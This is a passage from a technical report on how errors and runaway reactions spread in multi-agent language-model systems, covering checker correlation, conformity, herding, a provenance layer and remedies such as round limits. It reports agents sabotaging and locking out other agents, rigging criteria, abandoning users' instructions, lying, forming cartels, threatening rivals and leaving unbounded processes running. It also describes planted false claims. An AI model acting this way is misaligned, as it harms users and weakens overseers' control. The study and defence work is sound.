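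In chains of three, this score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. The researchers also followed individual claims from one agent to the next and classed 35.2% as corrected, 19.4% as weakened, 21.3% as errors that persisted and 7.3% as errors that grew. This suggests a low β in the earlier model, since the next agent often did not accept the error.

Part of the improvement came from the choice of models. GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B third, so the final score could have been better only because Llama scores better. In a separate test that varied the order, chains that ended with Llama scored 0.263 and 0.271, while those that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338 (lower is better). The scores for chains ending with GPT-5.3 are still better than its average of 0.418 when it wrote first, so seeing earlier answers probably helped too.

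However, accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 in the chains of three agents. Later agents deleted 11.4% of claims and sometimes spoiled or removed correct ones. An answer with fewer claims can contain fewer unsupported ones without being more useful. A single agent that could look up documents reached an accuracy of 0.815. Jamshidi and colleagues announce tests with planted errors and with chains of five and seven agents, but report no results for them.

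These findings are compatible with the near-total spread in Xie and colleagues' chains, because the agents had different jobs. An agent that answers the original question again has a chance to notice a mistake, while one that must write code from a colleague's design usually treats the design as given. In the Snowball pipelines, agents couldn't check the claims because they never saw the sources.

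### Which arrangement is safest?

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared six systems in which one agent made deliberate mistakes. They either rewrote that agent's instructions so it would make subtle errors or altered its messages directly. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchies, 10.5% in flat teams whose members all talked to each other, and 23.7% in one-way chains.

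The hierarchies that Huang and colleagues tested differ from the stars that Xie and colleagues tested. One had two debaters and a judge, who could compare their answers to the same question. A manager that gives each worker a different task cannot make this comparison. Huang and colleagues also planted most of their errors in agents that did the work. Performance fell further when they planted errors in agents that assigned tasks, which agrees with the hub experiment.

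The type of task and error also mattered. Performance dropped most in code generation (22.6%) and least in translation (4.7%). Agents noticed code that ran but did the wrong thing less easily than code with syntax errors. In one case, agents accepted faulty code because of a comment saying that a bug had been fixed. Obvious errors sometimes improved the result, because another agent asked for a rewrite that also removed an older mistake.

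These experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are several generations old. The ranking was the same for both, but current models may detect more errors, so the percentages are probably out of date.

Newer studies give more reason to doubt that one arrangement is always safest. Yu and colleagues used three Qwen models, two of them from 2026, and placed the same error either in one agent's input or in material that all the agents read. On average, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points when one agent received the error and by 16 to 27 when all of them did. With the oldest model, the shared error cut a mesh's accuracy from 38% to 8%, but the accuracy of a team with a feedback loop fell only from 34% to 28%. Protecting the shared input may therefore matter more than rearranging the agents.

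Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, directly tested the effect of the number of links. They gave one of six Grok 4.3 agents a false claim and varied how many neighbours each agent had.

| Neighbours per agent | Immediate neighbours that adopted the claim | Other agents that ever adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
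| 5 | 1.67 | 33% |

A third of neighbours adopted the claim in every network, so adding links spread it only by exposing more agents. However, the agents were following a rule based on how reliable their prompts said each source was. Two of the six agents always had less reliable information than the false report, and only those two could adopt the claim, so 33% was the highest possible result.

Links also help agents compare answers. Niu and colleagues calculate that if each agent is right 65% of the time, a majority vote needs 17 independent opinions to be right 90% of the time. Copies of one model don't give independent opinions, so extra links may help less than this while still spreading errors.

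Kim and colleagues report lower "error amplification" for teams with a central agent, but their measure estimates extra work instead of following errors, so it doesn't settle the question. The studies agree more than their rankings suggest. A central agent protects the team if it compares several answers and the error starts with a worker, but it spreads its own errors. A chain is risky when each agent builds on the last one's work, and much less so when each can go back to the original question and evidence.

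### Estimating β and δ from a team's own traces

β and δ depend heavily on the task and on how a claim is worded, so it is better to estimate them from a team's own traces than to use published values.

1. Collect mistakes that someone can check, such as a wrong price or a function that doesn't exist. Keep natural mistakes separate from planted ones, and word planted ones as the agents normally write.
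2. For each turn, record whose output was in the agent's context. This gives the network matrix A.
3. Label each agent after each turn as not exposed to the mistake, exposed but not using it, using it, or rejecting it. An agent uses a mistake if its result would change without it.
4. To estimate β, take the turns in which an agent that wasn't using the mistake read it from one other agent. Count the share in which it then began to use it.
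5. To estimate δ, take the turns in which an agent was already using the mistake. Count the share after which it no longer did. Include turns after the whole team had adopted the mistake.

Agents sometimes mention mistakes they didn't make, so a person should check a sample of the error labels. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an automatic judge that counted agents as wrong when they were reporting a teammate's error.

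Shared blind spots can also inflate the estimate of β, since an agent might have made the same mistake without reading it. Rerunning the hand-off with a corrected message shows how often this happens. Suppose agents adopt a mistake in 40 of 100 hand-offs, but also make it in 10 of 100 reruns with the correct message. Then β is (0.40 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 0.33. If an agent reads the mistake from m others at once, and p is the probability of adopting it after the same adjustment, then β is 1 − (1 − p)^(1/m).

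A hundred measurements per agent is a reasonable target. Yu and colleagues found that their estimates varied about a fifth as much with 100 measurements as with five, and that another 50 improved them little. Small samples leave δ especially uncertain. If agents dropped a mistake in 6 of 60 turns, the estimate of δ is 0.10, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.20. The interval is wider if many of the turns come from the same run.

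With β = 0.33 and δ = 0.10, a mistake by the first agent in a one-way pipeline of four reaches the last with probability 0.33³, or about 4%. The risk is higher when two agents keep reading each other's work. If one starts with the mistake, there is a 49% chance that both have it after three rounds and a 15% chance that neither does.

Before relying on such predictions, the team should test them on runs it didn't use for the estimates. If errors spread further than predicted from an orchestrator and less far from workers, each direction needs its own β. If errors still spread further than predicted, agents may be reading each other's work through a file or message board that is missing from A.

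## Checking work as it passes between agents

Checking work at a hand-off lowers β, the chance that the next agent adopts a mistake. How much it helps depends on what the checker compares the work with and whether the checker is likely to make the same mistake.

### What a check can test

Take the forecasting agent that misread 10.5K units on a chart as 105K and passed the figure to a purchasing agent. The team could test this message in four ways:

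- Format: a program checks that the message has all its fields and that the forecast is a whole number. The figure 105,000 passes, unless the program also questions any forecast far above last month's sales.
- Source: the agent must name the file its figure came from, and a program checks that the file exists and hasn't changed since. The misread chart passes, because it is real and current.
- Evidence: a second agent or a person opens the chart and reads the figure again. This catches the mistake unless the checker misreads the chart in the same way.
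- Result: a program runs the work itself, for example by testing code or recalculating a spreadsheet. Nobody can run a forecast in advance, so this check isn't available here.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Missing fields, impossible values | Anything wrong but plausible | Almost nothing |
| Source | Invented or outdated sources | Misread sources | Little, if agents record their sources |
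| Evidence | Claims that the source doesn't support | Errors in the source, and mistakes the checker shares | At least one model call, or a person's time |
| Result | Work that fails when it runs | Whatever the test doesn't cover | Seconds to hours |

The table lists the checks from weakest to strongest. Running the result is the strongest check because it doesn't rely on another agent's judgement, but the test must cover the combined work, as the web shop example showed.

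### Where to check

Format and source checks use so few resources that a team can run them at every hand-off. For other checks, the team can estimate how much harm each would prevent by multiplying the chance of a mistake, the share of mistakes the check catches and the harm done by a mistake that gets through.

Suppose an orchestrator's plan is wrong 5% of the time and a wrong plan wastes $60 of work. A worker's report is wrong 10% of the time, but redoing the affected work costs only $5. A check that catches 80% of mistakes and costs $1 saves an average of $2.40 per plan and $0.40 per report, so it is worth its cost only for plans. If a report triggers a $10,000 order that nobody can cancel, checking the report first saves $800 on average.

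False alarms reduce the benefit. If the check also rejects 10% of correct plans, then out of 100 plans it rejects 4 wrong ones and 9.5 correct ones. If each false alarm costs $10 to resolve, false alarms add $0.95 to the cost per plan and reduce the net saving from $1.40 to $0.45.

Checks that take a lot of time or compute are best used on the orchestrator's instructions, any material that all agents read, and the last step before an irreversible action. A pipeline also needs a check at an early hand-off, while the original sources are still available.

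### Why extra reviewers may add little

Reviewers can share a blind spot, as the five fraud detectors described earlier did. When three reviewers each miss 20% of errors, 0.8% of errors get past all three if their misses are independent, but 20% do if they all miss the same ones. Real reviewers fall between these extremes.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two checkers that miss errors with probabilities p₁ and p₂:

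P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation ρ is 0 if the checkers' mistakes are unrelated, and 1 if two equally accurate checkers always make the same mistakes. The researchers had 15 open-weight models judge true and false claims, and used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families.

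| Two checkers | Both miss an error |
|---|---|
| Each misses 20%, independent | 4.0% |
| Each misses 20%, ρ = 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Each misses 20%, ρ = 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Each misses 15%, ρ = 0.36 | 6.8% |

In this example, making both checkers somewhat more accurate helps more than choosing them from different families. Mixing families also helped little in the measurements. Pairs from one family accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for mixed pairs. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than pairs from one family (8.9% against 8.4%).

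The mistakes that more accurate models still make overlap more, which is a problem when one model checks another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models. When two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, but also between accurate models from different companies. When one model graded others, it overrated the less accurate ones because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer.

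Adding more judges also helps little when their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

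Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. Nine equally accurate judges whose errors were independent would almost never be wrong when they all agreed. However, Kohli defined the right answer as the majority opinion of 100 people and deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose.

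A similar pattern appears on questions with clearer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although on 98.4% of questions at least one model chose the right answer.

Voting cannot find the right answer when every model is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models open-ended mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 5.2% of them. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%, so a team that measures only how often pairs of checkers fail together may underestimate how often the whole panel fails. The 5.2% comes from just 17 problems that every model failed, and the true figure could be between 3% and 8%.

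A second checker can be useful despite these results. Chen also found that, among equally accurate groups, a varied group did better than a uniform one. In most of these tests, the models only answered questions, whereas a reviewer that opens the source or runs the program gains evidence that the first agent may not have had.

### A lying scout and a wrong consensus

Two experiments that Anthropic published in August 2026 tested whether agents know whom to believe. In the first, a listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't see. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts, each of which described a part of the world that overlapped with the others' parts. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but it could find out by noticing that one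 scout's reports contradicted the others'.

Anthropic compared the listeners with two simple rules. One averaged all reports, and the other ignored a scout once two others had contradicted it. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell as low as 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the rule that ignored a contradicted scout.

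The second was the scattered-facts experiment mentioned earlier, in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. Suppose all four agents know three good things about Ana and one about Ben, and each also knows one further good thing about Ben that nobody else knows. Each agent then knows three points for Ana and two for Ben, but together they know five for Ben. Ben is the better choice, but the group can discover this only if the agents mention their private facts and take each other's seriously. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) adapted it for language models.

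In 400 trials per model, the agents discussed the options and then voted. Only the Mythos 5 groups usually chose the better option. The other groups chose it in 17% to 36% of trials, which is worse than the 50% expected by chance. Agents either didn't mention their private facts or didn't press them once a consensus had formed.

Greater distrust of a lone dissenter would help in the first experiment, where the one scout report that disagrees with the rest is probably a lie. It would hurt in the second, because the one agent in the hiring group that disagrees may hold the fact that should decide the matter. Anthropic concludes that making agents more or less sceptical in general can't fix both problems, because either change makes one of them worse.

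A better rule is to consider how the reports differ. The lying scout contradicts others about something they also saw, so the listener can compare the reports. The agent with a private fact about Ben adds something the others couldn't have known, so their silence isn't evidence against it. The sensible response is to check that fact at its source.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured this trade-off in 23 open-weight models. Each model answered a question alone, then was told that four other models had all given a different answer. When the four were wrong, the tested models abandoned 22.8% of their correct answers on a general-knowledge test and 71.0% on short factual questions.

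The researchers then tried five prompts meant to make models more independent. Every prompt that clearly helped models keep correct answers also made them less willing to accept corrections. On the general-knowledge test, Reflection, the strongest published method, raised the share of correct answers that models kept by 7.9 percentage points but lowered the share of wrong answers they corrected by 15.3 points. Reflection is therefore worth using only if an agent is right and its peers wrong at least about twice as often as the reverse.

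### Herding among agents

In these tests, the group's opinion was fixed in advance. Agents that act one after another and see earlier choices can also create a false consensus themselves, as in the informational cascades described earlier. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* with 13 models and 168,480 agents, following Music Lab, a well-known experiment with people.

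Each agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. For each model, one group of 1,440 agents worked without seeing other agents' choices. Another 16 groups of 720 agents each saw how often earlier agents in their own group had recommended each song. Half of these groups saw the titles in random order, and half saw the most recommended songs first.

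When agents saw the counts, their recommendations moved away from those of the independent group. With titles in random order, the shift was about nine times as large as in the human experiment, and with popular songs first, it was four times as large. For all 13 models, when popular songs came first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to the independent group did.

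In 15 of 16 human groups, people corrected themselves over time, and their later choices matched the independent ranking more closely than their early ones. The models' later choices sometimes moved closer to that ranking and sometimes further from it, with almost no change on average when popular songs came first.

More capable models generally herded less, so current models may do better than these averages suggest. When popular songs came first, GPT-5 came close to the human level, while the small Gemma 3 4B shifted more than eight times as far. The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to real songs and chose how many to try. The experiment shows that agents copy each other, but not how often this leads to a factual error, because a song has no correct rating.

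### Recording where each claim came from

Xie and colleagues, whose model of error spread the previous section describes, also built a layer of software that sits between agents and checks their messages. It works in four steps:

1. A language model splits each message into single claims.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with a record of claims already confirmed. It marks a claim green if it follows from them, red if it contradicts them and yellow if it does neither.
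3. Green claims pass. The layer sends red claims back to the sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a new version.
4. A chosen policy decides what happens to yellow claims. The layer can pass them on with a warning, verify only those from central agents, or verify all of them with a knowledge base and another language model.

The record shows who introduced each claim and what it rests on, so people can also use it later to trace a mistake. The layer limits retries to avoid endless rejections, then removes any claim that is still red.

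The researchers planted false claims in three agent frameworks, some of them presented as company policy or an urgent security fix.

| Protection | Runs whose final result was free of the error | Tokens per usable, error-free result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 12,700 | 92 seconds |
| Pass yellow claims with a warning | 89% | 21,200 | 150 seconds |
| Verify yellow claims from central agents | 93% | 30,800 | 180 seconds |
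| Verify all yellow claims | 94% | 57,600 | 218 seconds |

Verifying every doubtful claim used almost twice as many tokens as verifying only those from central agents and prevented hardly any more errors. This supports the advice to put resource-intensive checks where many agents read the output. Unprotected runs in a related test used about 7,400 tokens and 41 seconds, but only 2% stayed free of the error.

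Finding an error did little good if the layer couldn't block it. When the researchers turned off blocking but kept the checks, only 3% of runs stayed free of the error. A rival method that judged whole messages blocked too much. It kept the error out of 79% of final results, but only 11% of its runs produced a usable result.

The 89% is an average, and results were much worse in some settings. In LangGraph, the policy that used the fewest resources kept out only 58% of errors presented as company policy, and all three policies kept out 77% of those presented as security fixes.

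The layer's design also has gaps. It can't flag a fact that an agent failed to mention, so it wouldn't have helped the groups with scattered facts. If it wrongly confirms a claim, anything that follows from that claim is also marked green. A confirmed claim can become outdated, for example if another agent changes the file it describes, so the record should store the file's version too. A new figure such as the misread forecast would probably be yellow, and verifying it would help only if the verifier could see the chart. The tests used planted errors, so they don't show how many of the agents' own mistakes the layer would catch.

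### Comparing the remedies

No single remedy works against every kind of error.

| Remedy | One agent's mistake | A wrong consensus | A shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked results | Strong | Strong | Strong, if the test covers it |
| A different model as checker | Useful | Useful if it judges alone | Weak |
| Answers before discussion | Useful | Stops copying but doesn't supply missing facts | None |
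| Source labels | Useful if the reader opens the source | Useful if the reader opens the source | Weak |
| A person at chosen points | Strong but slow | Strong if the person sees the evidence | Often useful |

Machine-checked results should avoid the trade-off between stubbornness and gullibility. Having models work through the question before answering was the only method Hussain and Nielbo found that made them better both at keeping correct answers and at accepting corrections. It raised the two rates by 7.2 and 9.6 percentage points, but only in subjects such as mathematics where the models could usually derive the answer. On harder science questions, where their derivations were often wrong, it had the same trade-off as the other methods. A program's calculation or test should be more reliable than a model's own derivation, though the researchers haven't tested this.

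A team that uses different models as checkers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. After correcting for models' tendency to say yes, they found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers this way. The method can't detect a shared error when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

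*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) shows the benefit of answering before discussion. Agents had to work out which part of their own system had caused a failure. When each agent wrote its own assessment and then voted privately, the group did better than a single evaluator in all nine combinations of model and test. When agents read each other's assessments before voting, they tended to blame the same part, often the wrong one. Letting them question each other didn't recover the lost accuracy.

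If the agents in the hiring groups only answered privately, they would choose the wrong candidate, because each agent's own facts favour that candidate. It is probably better for every agent to first list its facts without giving an opinion, then judge the full list alone before the votes are counted.

Source labels help if they lead to evidence, but a label that gives only the speaker's rank can do harm. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four small models the answers of six simulated peers who disagreed with each other. When one peer had a title such as "team leader", the models abandoned 20.6% of their correct answers, up from 15.6%, and corrected a slightly smaller share of their wrong ones. A useful label for the forecast would name the chart and its version, so the purchasing agent can open it.

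Showing a human reviewer only the cases on which two checkers disagree saves the reviewer's scarce time, but it hides the errors that both checkers miss. If each checker misses 20% of errors, with a correlation of 0.36 between their misses, about half of the errors that one checker misses also get past the other. The reviewer should therefore also check a random sample of the results that both checkers approved, and every payment, deletion or other irreversible action should require the reviewer's approval. The reviewer should see the original evidence before the agents' verdicts, since someone who reads a unanimous recommendation first may go along with it.

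## Preventing runaway reactions between agents

When agents react to each other, the effect can keep growing over many exchanges even though each step looks reasonable. A reviewer who checks each piece of work separately can miss the problem.

### Feedback gain

Suppose a coding agent and a reviewing agent each send an average of 0.8 messages for every message they receive. One message leads to 0.8 replies, which lead to 0.64 further replies, and so on. The total, including the first message, averages 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. If each agent instead sends 1.2 messages for every one it receives, the number of messages grows by 44% per round trip and is 38 times as large after ten round trips.

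The factor by which a disturbance changes on one trip around the loop is the feedback gain. With two agents, it is the product of their responses:

g = r₁ × r₂

After n trips, the disturbance is gⁿ times its original size, so it dies out if g is below one and grows if g is above one. One agent can react strongly and the disturbance will still die out if the other reacts weakly enough. For example, responses of 2 and 0.4 give a gain of 0.8. If g is exactly one, as with two agents that answer every message once, the exchange continues forever without growing, which is a livelock.

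### Two bookselling programs

In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen described two Amazon sellers offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book. The copies cost $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95 when Eisen's laboratory first found them, according to Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011). Eisen watched the prices and worked out the pattern, which he describes in a passage quoted in Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon*. Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price to 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

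Each seller's pricing rule made sense on its own. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than Bordeebook. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* explains that Bordeebook probably didn't own the book and needed a margin to buy a copy elsewhere if someone ordered it. But together the rules multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684 each day, an increase of about 27%.

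These multipliers closely reproduce the recorded prices. Starting from $2,198,177.95, two rounds give $3,536,675, within a dollar of a price Eisen recorded. Ten rounds give $23,698,697, only $41 more than the recorded peak of $23,698,655.93. At one round a day, Eisen saw about the last ten days of the rise. If bordeebook's price had started at $100, it would have taken 42 rounds to reach the price the laboratory noticed and 52 to pass $20 million.

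Profnath cut its price to $106.23 on 18 April, and bordeebook followed with $134.97, again 1.270589 times as much. Kent Anderson (2011) reports in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* that the price was back up to $237.19 by 23 April. It rose more slowly than before, but the rise shows that resetting a price doesn't help for long if the programs keep reacting to each other.

Changing the multipliers would not have been a good solution either. If profnath had undercut its rival by 25%, the gain would have been 0.95 and both prices would have gradually fallen towards zero. The programs needed limits that didn't depend on the other seller, such as a minimum based on cost and a maximum of $200. A maximum in either program would have stopped the prices from rising.

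The mistake did little harm, since the programs reacted only once a day and a buyer was unlikely to pay millions for the book. If they had reacted once per second, the price would have risen from $100 to over $20 million in less than a minute.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped cause a steep fall and recovery in US share prices, all within little more than half an hour. Staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated this "Flash Crash" and published their findings that September (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010).

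The findings quoted in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, begin with a mutual fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company's program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

High volume often means there are plenty of buyers, but volume also rises when traders keep reselling the same contracts to each other. In that case, the program sells faster even though nobody wants to keep what it sells. This loop alone has a gain above one only if each contract sold leads to more than about 11 trades within a minute, because 0.09 × 11.1 ≈ 1. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once its price drops to a set level, and these sales also pushed some prices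 down further.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program begins to sell |
| 2:45:28 | It has sold about 35,000 contracts. Offers to buy cover fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of the number that morning. The exchange pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and soon begins to recover |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
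| 3:08 | The E-mini and most other securities are back near their earlier prices |

The exchange's software triggered the five-second pause automatically. It stops trading when a chain of stop-loss orders would move the price beyond a preset range, which was six index points for the E-mini. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave buyers time to return, and that the index price then rose by more than 40 points in three minutes. The timing supports this explanation, though a single event can't show what would have happened without the pause. Individual shares kept trading at absurd prices because the pause covered only the E-mini.

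Researchers still disagree about the cause. Kirilenko and colleagues studied every E-mini trade from that day and the three days before, and found that the fastest automated traders didn't change their trading pattern when prices fell. These traders and the slower market makers together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, far fewer than the 75,000 the fund wanted to sell. In an earlier version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the fast traders didn't trigger the crash but did make prices swing more. If so, testing each program on a calm day wouldn't have revealed the danger. The official investigators relied partly on early results from this research, so the two accounts aren't fully independent.

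Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, point to a breakdown in the trading that links markets. Normally, some traders buy a security where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, which lets a large seller in one market reach buyers in others. Shortly before the crash, prices in different markets stopped matching, and the shares that first showed this gap were the first to crash, according to INSEAD Knowledge. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive.

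Even the fund's own orders are disputed. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program never submitted orders that would execute immediately, while Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were of that kind. Investigators had detailed trading records but couldn't agree on what caused a fall that took less than fifteen minutes.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

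The bookselling programs followed fixed rules, but language-model agents can change tactics when another agent gets in their way. Anthropic tested this in the experiment where three agents had to rewrite the same program in different languages. The agents were copies of one model, each on its own virtual machine, and the program ran on a fourth machine that all three could change. At the start, no agent knew the others existed. The researchers watched them for four hours and repeated the test 120 times per model.

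All the models tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. The agents began to sabotage each other while protecting their own work, and each defensive step gave the others a reason to escalate. Anthropic sorted the results into four groups:

- Force: one agent locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one agent refused to continue.
- Truce: all agents agreed to stop or found another way to settle the matter.
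- No settlement: the conflict was still going on after four hours.

Runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce 98% of the time. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement, and dozens were still unresolved at the end. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

The 98% figure covers only how the runs ended, so it makes Mythos 5 look more restrained than it was. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force, then undid its actions and agreed to a truce. On a real server, customers could have lost access in the meantime.

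Agents can also reach a truce without giving their users what they wanted. In many successful runs, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked for a human. But in several Mythos 5 runs, they held a contest to see which language made the program run fastest. In one of these, the agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The other two agents accepted defeat and abandoned their users' instructions. A user may have had a good reason to choose a slower language, such as having staff who already knew it.

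### Why capability did not steadily bring restraint

Anthropic concludes that the Mythos models aren't strictly better at settling such conflicts, even though Mythos 5 reached the most truces. A more capable agent may be better at working out that the others have conflicting orders, which helps it end the conflict. But it can also take forceful action sooner and more effectively, so its first reaction may be stronger even if it later stops reacting.

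Anthropic suggests that restraint requires an agent to consider what other agents are trying to do and how they will respond, and to be willing to stop and ask a person when its instructions conflict with something else. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider other agents' aims and responses. Developers train agents to overcome obstacles without help, and an agent trained this way may treat other agents as obstacles.

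In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Will Anderson (2026) expects this problem to grow if developers reward persistence more strongly. Training agents to resist manipulation could have the same effect by making them hold on to their current goal. In Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses, Claude models lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents, and it disappeared when the company left that training out for Opus 4.8. This suggests the training mattered more than general ability.

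Training agents to cooperate more carries the opposite risk, that an agent will defer to its group and give up its own task when the others are wrong. Will Anderson therefore sees a tension between avoiding conflict and avoiding harmful cooperation, and researchers don't yet know how to balance the two.

Anthropic's test is limited evidence about ordinary teams. The agents were copies of one model, so they were likely to misread the situation in the same way. They could not all carry out their instructions, and the researchers don't report a version in which the agents knew about each other from the start. The test therefore doesn't show how often such conflicts occur or how many a simple warning would prevent. However, Anthropic designed it after seeing similar behaviour in real use.

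### Conversations and processes that don't stop

Agents can also keep each other busy without any conflict. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with a comment and a further question. Each message required one reply, so the gain (the number of replies per message) was exactly one.

In the first version of the study, from February 2026, Shapira and colleagues reported that this exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. In a later version, they corrected the duration to about an hour, removed the token count, and reported that the agents themselves stopped the scheduled jobs that kept the exchange going. The original figures work out to fewer than 300 tokens an hour, very little for two agents in constant conversation. Even 60,000 tokens would cost only 60 cents at $10 per million. The exchange is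 therefore weak evidence that conversations between agents run for days or cost much. During that hour, though, the agents took on a new project and designed a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for.

The same study gives better evidence about forgotten background processes. A researcher asked Ash to record the time of its last check in a file and monitor whether the file became outdated. Ash started two programs with no stopping condition, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and announced that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and programs that would be hard to stop later, but left the existing two running. Flux set up a job to check indefinitely for messages from Ash. Shapira and colleagues don't give the cost of these processes, which would depend on how long they ran.

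An agent can also react to itself. Flux once mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began publishing its source code so the two could compare code. Ash noticed the error but didn't step in, and Flux recognized the mistake after about six minutes.

Agents can't always stop a conversation by deciding to. In another test, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but replied again whenever someone addressed it, because it had no way to block incoming messages. The harness should therefore enforce a limit on replies.

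People can also see a loop where none exists. Before these tests, an owner shut down Flux because two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. Checking who sent the messages that keep an agent going before stopping it can help prevent this mistake.

### Ways to stop a reaction early

Giving each resource one owner stops agents from competing to control it. In the rewriting experiment, one agent could have had the sole right to change the server, while the others sent it proposals. The agents' instructions would still have conflicted, but the result would have been a rejected proposal instead of a series of overwritten versions. Access rights must enforce this ownership, because instructions alone did little to prevent takeovers in the ClashBench tests. However, the owner can become a bottleneck.

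Telling agents about each other takes almost no effort. A useful notice lists the other agents, their tasks and the person who assigned them, and explains that an unexpected change probably comes from one of those agents. In the Django experiment, a short message about the other agent's change usually prevented the failure. Such a notice has not been tested as a way to prevent sabotage when the instructions are incompatible, but it would at least make an agent less likely to mistake another agent for an intruder.

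A limit on message rounds ends exchanges with a gain of one or more, in which each message triggers at least one more on average. A rate limit only slows them down. Suppose the harness allows two agents ten rounds on a task. It should count their messages about that task across all conversations, so that starting a new one doesn't reset the count. At the limit, it stops delivering messages and sends the person in charge a summary of what is unresolved. Some useful discussions will need more than ten rounds, so the person must be able to extend the limit. Background processes need a similar rule, such as stopping after an hour unless an agent or person gives a reason to renew them.

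A rule can also limit the gain directly. For example, an agent that finds its work undone may restore it once, but if the work is undone again, the agent must stop and report the problem. Two agents that follow this rule can't escalate for long. Comparing fingerprints of the shared state can reveal these reversals, just as it can reveal a livelock.

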